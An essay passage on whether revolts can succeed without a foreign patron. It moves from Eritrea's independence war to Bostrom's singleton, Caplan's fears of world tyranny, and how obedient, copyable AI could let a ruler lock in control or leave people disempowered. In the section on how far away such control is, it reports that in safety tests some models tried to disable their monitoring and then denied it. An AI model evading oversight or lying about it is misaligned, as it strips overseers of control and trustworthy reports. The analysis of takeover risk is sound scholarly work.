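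Sudan, Eritrea's western neighbour, mattered to the rebels for longer than gifts from any Arab government. Chelli (2024), in *Eritrea 1960–94*, finds that refuge there was militarily important because it let the rebels retreat, regroup and receive supplies. Recruits also came from among the refugees in Sudan, and food came across the border during the 1980s famine. Sudanese governments supported the rebels when they wanted to punish Ethiopia for helping insurgents in southern Sudan, and dropped them when relations improved. One Eritrean strategist said President Numeiri's policy was to hold the stick in the middle so he could hit either side. But the rebels often moved weapons through Sudan even when its government opposed them, because its officials were corrupt and the state was weak.

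The Eritreans nearly won in 1977. Army officers had overthrown Ethiopia's emperor three years earlier, and the new regime, soon led by Mengistu Haile Mariam, was also at war with Somalia. The rebels held almost all of Eritrea outside a few towns. Then the Soviet Union switched its support from Somalia to Ethiopia. *Detailed Overviews of 41 Insurgency Cases*, a collection of RAND case studies, puts Soviet support for Ethiopia at more than $10 billion in aid and 1,000 military advisers. Ethiopia received more aid in a few months of 1977 and 1978 than the Americans had given it in over twenty years. Its army recovered about 90 per cent of Eritrea, and the EPLF retreated to the northern mountains around the town of Nakfa.

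The EPLF survived there without any superpower's help. The United States refused to support it even after Ethiopia had joined the Soviet side, partly because the EPLF was Marxist. In 1982 Mengistu sent 120,000 soldiers against it in an offensive called Red Star. They outnumbered the rebels by about eight to one but failed to take Nakfa and suffered as many as 40,000 casualties. The rebels captured a great deal of Soviet equipment in these years, so the weapons Moscow sent to Ethiopia ended up arming them too.

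It is less clear whether the EPLF could have won if Soviet aid had continued, because the Ethiopians' worst defeat came after the aid had shrunk but before it ended. Deliveries to Ethiopia from the Soviet Union and its allies fell to $774 million in 1985 and $292 million in 1986. In March 1988 the EPLF destroyed a large Ethiopian force at Afabet, killing at least 15,000 soldiers by most accounts. According to the Library of Congress, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Mengistu that year that further support would depend on reform. Moscow refused new arms contracts in 1990 but honoured the existing agreement.

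The Library of Congress, in *The Demise of the Military Government*, names the loss of Soviet support and a failed coup in May 1989 as perhaps the two crucial factors in Mengistu's fall. After the coup, whole units joined the rebels with their weapons. If Soviet deliveries had stayed at their earlier level, the EPLF would probably still have kept its mountains, as it had against the Red Star offensive, but Ethiopia might have held the capital, Asmara, and the ports for many more years. Ethiopia fits the pattern in RAND's broader survey of insurgencies, which found that governments receiving money and equipment from abroad lost more often than those with no foreign support, and that aid almost always made them dependent on the sponsor.

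The EPLF also had allies inside Ethiopia. It trained and armed rebels in the neighbouring province of Tigray, and later sent its own units to fight beside them. One of its commanders reportedly said that the road to Asmara ran through Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital. In May 1991 the EPLF took Asmara, and a coalition led by the Tigrayans took Addis Ababa a few days later. The new Ethiopian government agreed to a referendum, and Eritrea became independent in 1993. These allies were subjects of the same ruler, so they were neither a patron nor a rival state. They tied down Ethiopian troops much as unrest elsewhere in the British Empire had tied down British troops in 1921, to Ireland's benefit, but the EPLF had sought this effect deliberately.

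Without Syrian and Iraqi weapons, the Eritrean revolt would probably have grown more slowly, and without Sudan it might well have died in the late 1970s or during the famine. Eritrea is therefore not a case of victory without a patron, and it does not add to the evidence against the strong version of the claim. It does not refute the weak version either, because Ethiopia had hostile neighbours throughout the war.

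A comparison with the Kurds of northern Iraq suggests that self-reliance still made a difference. The Kurds also revolted in 1961 and fought from mountains beside a friendly border. By 1974 they had about 50,000 fighters and heavy weapons from Iran, and tried to fight the Iraqi army in open battle. In 1975 the Shah of Iran abandoned them in exchange for territory, and Iraq crushed the revolt. The EPLF lost Cuban, Libyan and South Yemeni support after 1977 but fought on for more than a decade, because it had its own money and captured weapons, and because no Sudanese government managed to close the border permanently.

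## Revolt under a single world power without rivals

France, Britain and Ethiopia all had foreign enemies to worry about while they fought rebels, but a singleton would have none. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) specified that it could prevent internal and external threats and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies existed within its reach.

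A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist. Bostrom also includes a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A singleton could leave room for many groups with different aims, and a machine might enforce only a few background rules, so that people hardly noticed it. A singleton could also do a lot of good, for example by ending arms races, which separate governments find hard to stop.

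Citizens of a world republic could vote their government out, but that might not help a small nation that wanted to leave. In 1918, most of the MPs Ireland elected to Westminster supported independence, but British MPs heavily outnumbered them.

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton has the power to prevent internal threats, so a world government that rebels overthrew was not a singleton, at least by the end. The definition doesn't settle whether people could overthrow a government that had conquered the whole world, because such a government might have no foreign rivals and still be unable to trust its own army. That depends on whether any world power could gain complete control over its subjects, and how long it could keep it. Bostrom left this open, writing that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies developed in the right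 way.

History offers no direct test, since a world government has arguably never existed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* notes. Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and alliances of states. But the number of independent states rose when the European empires broke up, a process that included the independence of Haiti, Ireland and India. *The Time of Perils* (2025) uses several theories of international relations to argue that humanity, if it survives, will probably unite under a "world system of governance". This includes any global institutions that settle disputes and reduce competition between great powers, a much weaker condition than Bostrom's singleton.

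### Caplan's argument about world tyranny

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a world government could make tyranny last much longer than it has in the past. In extracts that Econlib (2005) published while the book was in preparation, Caplan began by noting that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and its Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asked whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived, or whether these rulers made mistakes that a later one could avoid.

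Caplan thought a regime's survival depended mainly on succession. A regime outlasts its founder in the same form only if the next leaders are just as committed to it, so the founder would like to keep them from learning that people live better elsewhere. But a state that cuts itself off from the world falls behind its rivals, so it has to expose its future leaders to what Caplan called "demoralizing outside influences". A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, and its officials would have no freer or richer country to visit. It would also never face a foreign army like the ones that defeated Hitler.

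Ilya Somin, a law professor writing at The Volokh Conspiracy, wrote that nobody could emigrate from a world government. If it were also undemocratic, its subjects would have no recourse except violent rebellion. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* notes that the example of Western countries helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. Bostrom listed similar ways that other states limit the damage a bad government can do, and thought none would work in a bad singleton.

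Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. *Stable totalitarianism*, by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a similar outcome below 1 per cent over roughly the next century. These figures are closer than they look, because a risk of half a per cent per century adds up to about 5 per cent over ten centuries. Both are guesses, as their authors more or less admit.

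One of Caplan's readers, Herb Kahler, objected that a would-be world dictator would lose an outside enemy to justify emergency powers. India in 1942 supports this, since the war with Japan made Britain quicker to use force and quietened its critics at home. But a ruler can also blame enemies within, as Stalin did, so the loss might not matter much.

Caplan's argument also explains how tyrannies soften from the top better than it explains revolts. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue did not need a foreign example to know that slavery was bad, and many remembered life before it in Africa. Under a world tyranny, though, such memories would die with the first generation. Later generations could compare their lives only with history, and the government could rewrite the history books.

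### Which openings would remain

A single world power would have no rivals to arm its rebels or draw its troops away. The absence of rivals would have hurt the rebels of Saint-Domingue most, because the French commissioners offered them freedom when war had left the commissioners desperate for soldiers. A government that had just conquered the world could be as short of men and money as Britain was in 1921, which might help rebels for a few years. If they had not won by then, the government would recover, and with no borders to defend, it could use its whole army against them.

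Rebels would also lose money from abroad. The Dáil's supporters could sell bonds openly in New York because the city was outside British control, but a single world power would control every place where rebels might try the same. Sympathisers in other provinces might still smuggle some cash, but they could not sell bonds openly.

Foreign opinion would no longer exist, but domestic opinion might still matter. British voters would not accept the methods needed to hold Ireland, and the voters of a world republic might likewise refuse to hold a province by force. A world dictator would not have to answer to voters, and a republic might not remain one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which criticises the idea of an American project to build superintelligence, warns that if the project succeeded, liberal democracy would rely on "the goodwill and competence" of the few people in control of it.

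Disease would be little help to the rebels. Yellow fever destroyed Leclerc's army, but there is now a vaccine, and machines cannot catch it. The nearest equivalent for machines is a software flaw. So many of Leclerc's soldiers died because almost none of them was immune to the virus, and copies of one AI system would similarly share the same weaknesses. But the fever spread without any help from the rebels, while someone would have to find a software flaw and exploit it before the ruler repaired it.

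Even without a rival, revolts elsewhere could draw away some of a world power's troops, as unrest in Iraq and Egypt did during Ireland's revolt. Suppose the power governs 100 provinces and has enough mobile troops to crush ten revolts at a time. If the provinces rise one by one, it can defeat them all. If thirty rise in the same week, twenty face only their local garrisons, and some will probably win. The rebels would have to agree on a date without the government finding out, or follow one another's example very quickly, as the Indian sailors did in 1946. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, points out that technology has given rebels new tools, such as encrypted messages, and governments new ways to watch them. He thinks there is a credible chance that the balance will shift in governments' favour.

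Splits among the rulers may be the rebels' best hope, because they would create rivals. If two generals divided the world's army between them, each would want allies, and one might offer a province its freedom in return for recruits. Ethiopia's rebels gained whole army units this way after the failed coup of 1989. A world power run by human beings would probably have a serious split eventually.

The rulers might also lose the will to rule. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan argued that revolutions bring ruthless believers to power, but that a stable regime attracts cautious careerists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. In Caplan's view, Mikhail Gorbachev could have kept power only by returning to mass murder, and was too squeamish to do it. This process doesn't depend on other countries, so if Caplan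 is right, a world tyranny might soften in much the same way, which counts against his fear that it would last. The evidence is thin, however, because there have been few such regimes, and North Korea is still very harsh under the third ruler from the same family.

A world power run by people would depend on those it ruled. Britain left India once it could no longer count on its Indian staff. A world government would need police, clerks and soldiers in every province, and most of them would have to be local. A revolt against human rulers would still be harder than any in this history, because the rebels would have no outside help. But the rulers' dependence on local staff would give it a reasonable chance over a century or two.

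### Soldiers and officials that a ruler can copy

A revolt's remaining chances depend on people who work for the government refusing orders, changing sides or losing heart. Advanced AI could reduce those chances by replacing these people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI could let an ever smaller group watch and control a population without needing millions of willing officials.

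William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), treat a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI itself. They argue that a global government could use AI to keep itself in power for an extremely long time. Writers on the subject call it *lock-in* when a regime or set of values becomes able to persist almost indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse draw on *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

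A ruler would first train one AI system and test it until it seemed completely obedient, then copy it into weapons, police stations, courts and tax offices. An Indian constable in 1946 had a reason to disobey, because he had to wonder who would be paying him the next year, but a copied system would have no such reason. The ruler could also test the system in thousands of staged mutinies before giving it any weapons, which no general can do with recruits.

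AI might also solve the problem of succession. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and police, with instructions to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. Digital error correction would keep the system from changing. Suppose a computer stores three copies of each digit of a program, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in a given year. At the end of the year, the computer compares the copies and restores whichever value appears at least twice. This fails only if two or three copies are corrupt, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent. More copies and more frequent checks can make the chance of failure as small as the ruler likes. Human institutions have no comparable way to preserve their goals, so Lloyd George could not ensure that British politicians in 1947 would want what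 he had wanted in 1921.

But error correction only preserves the program. If the system started with the wrong goals, it would keep them, and even a system with the right goals might behave unexpectedly in untested circumstances.

An army of identical copies carries another risk, because whatever leads one soldier to mutiny could lead all of them to do it. British rule survived 1857 partly because only one of the East India Company's three armies mutinied. The ruler could guard against a general mutiny by using several different systems to watch one another, but they might then split in a dispute. Neither a mutiny nor a split would necessarily free anyone, since a machine army that overthrew its human ruler might go on ruling everyone else.

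### Governments that do not need their subjects

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without any dictator planning it. They think economies and governments have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to work, think and pay taxes. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, which gives workers money to spend and makes strikes effective. People also use their influence deliberately when they vote or boycott, but Kulveit and colleagues believe that being needed has mattered more than most people realise, because it has always been there.

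If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose their power and most people would lose their main source of income. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to give its citizens a say. Companies and governments that kept people in important jobs would lose out to competitors that did not, so even leaders who disliked the change would feel pressure to accept it.

In 1909, Gandhi described how Indians could end British rule by refusing to cooperate with it. That method would have little effect on a government with automated offices and an automated economy. Such a government would also have less reason to keep its subjects alive. By contrast, France could not profit from an empty Saint-Domingue, because it needed people to grow the colony's sugar and coffee.

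A government that loses the incentive to look after people may still treat them well. Parents care for children who bring in no money, and a government might keep holding elections because the people who ran it believed in them. Citizens could also own shares in AI companies or receive a public income. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of outcome as relative disempowerment, in which people are well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, which is worse, people struggle to afford land, energy and food. Owning property gives people more bargaining power, but a government that controls the army can take that property away.

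The argument also fits a world power less well than it might seem to. Competition drives gradual disempowerment, and a government with no rivals could afford to keep human officials even if machines were cheaper. A secure and well-meaning world power might be able to stop the process. A tyrannical one would still want to replace its officials and soldiers with machines, because humans might mutiny.

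People who were no longer needed might also forget how to govern. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions lose expert staff once machines make the decisions, and that rebuilding the lost expertise eventually costs too much. Sahoo's simulations reach that point within a few decades, but the general argument is more convincing than the dates, which depend on the model's assumptions. Sinn Féin had people who could run courts and councils, and Congress had governed provinces before 1939. A movement without such experience would have more trouble convincing people that it could govern.

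### When disempowerment becomes permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count humanity as permanently disempowered only if it loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and permanently loses any realistic means of getting it back. This could happen even if people remained numerous and prosperous. Depending on machines or giving up control for a limited time does not meet this standard.

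Sienicki and Sienicki use *H* for how much influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Q* for the probability that they avoid losing it permanently. A low *H* does not imply a low *Q*. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue had almost no influence in 1790, but by 1804 they had their own state. Someone who looked only at their situation in 1790 would probably not have predicted this.

Ord's standard is somewhat looser. A dystopia can count as an existential catastrophe even if escape is possible, so long as it closes off almost all of humanity's potential. If it ends with humanity's chances intact, he calls it a dark age.

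Even a very small yearly chance of successful revolt adds up over long periods. Suppose that each year the subjects of a world power have one chance in a thousand of overthrowing it. The probability that it survives for 1,000 years is then 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. After 5,000 years it is less than 1 per cent. Such a tyranny could ruin hundreds of generations, but it would almost certainly end eventually.

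If the government gets better at preventing revolts, so that its yearly chance of being overthrown halves every century, its risk is about 0.1 in the first century, 0.05 in the second and 0.025 in the third. The total over all centuries never exceeds 0.2, which leaves a probability of about 82 per cent that it is never overthrown. A government can therefore achieve lock-in without being invulnerable from the start, provided it improves its control quickly enough, and its subjects' best chances come early. The figures are invented, but they show why a long record of fallen empires is only limited comfort. An AI-run government might become steadily harder to overthrow, which those empires did not.

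### How far away such control is

Today's AI systems are not reliably obedient. In published safety tests, some models have tried to switch off the mechanisms meant to monitor them, then denied it when questioned. A dictator who gave weapons to such systems would take a considerable risk.

Such failures are weak grounds for hope. They were not attempts to free anyone, whereas Dessalines and his troops left Leclerc to join others fighting for their freedom. A ruler also would not need perfect obedience. Britain ruled India for ninety years after an army mutiny. Machines would only have to be more dependable than human soldiers to make revolt harder than it is now. AI companies want obedient systems for ordinary commercial reasons, so the research a future dictator would need is already under way.

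Nobody has a large enough lead in AI to dominate the world. Bostrom thought a singleton, a single world power without rivals, could form if one group made a breakthrough in AI and used it to stop everyone else from catching up. At present, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all build models near the front of the field, and none is far ahead of the others.

But all three companies are American, so close competition between them does not mean two countries are level. One government could take control of all three. Also, outsiders can compare only the models the companies have released. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does today.

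Other governments would probably try to stop anyone close to world domination. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how one state's rise alarms its rivals and predicts that AI will intensify this competition, since a state could use it to dominate the others. 80,000 Hours cites such resistance as one reason for its low estimate of the risk. The resistance would have to come before the leading state had won, because afterwards nobody outside its control would be left to organise it.

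### Whether a rival AI power would free anyone

The world might instead end up with several powerful AI systems, or several states that depend on them. Their human subjects would then have a ruler with rivals, which they need according to the weak version of the claim, but it is less clear that those rivals would help them.

Spain and Britain each helped the rebels of Saint-Domingue for a time, although both defended slavery. Both used the rebels for their own purposes, but the rebels still gained a great deal, partly because the Europeans were so short of men. The French commissioners needed armed men who already lived in the colony so badly that they offered them freedom in return for their support.

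In Saint-Domingue, the war among the empires helped the slaves because it made them valuable as soldiers. An AI power that could build its own soldiers would have much less reason to offer people freedom in return for fighting. If machines can do everything people can do, more cheaply, a war between AI powers might not make anyone valuable in this way. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that competition between AI systems will protect human beings.

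People could still be useful in other ways. They might know where a government's power stations and data centres are and be able to get inside them. Helping them would also take few resources, and rulers have often armed a competitor's rebels to cause trouble. A state with human voters might even help out of principle, as some members of the French Convention did when they voted to abolish slavery. People could reasonably expect weapons and information from a rival AI power, at least for a while, but they would have much less reason to expect freedom.

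Rivals also cooperate when they share a fear. British ministers let Bonaparte's fleet sail for Saint-Domingue in 1801 because they too wanted former slaves back under control. AI powers that all ruled over people might likewise agree not to encourage revolts, since a successful one could inspire their own subjects to rebel.

Even a rival that kept its promises might want to stay afterwards, as Nehru feared Japan would if it drove the British out of India. The former slaves of Saint-Domingue kept the British out with their own army and a disease that killed newly arrived Europeans. People who escaped one AI power with the help of another would need a comparable way to make their helper leave.
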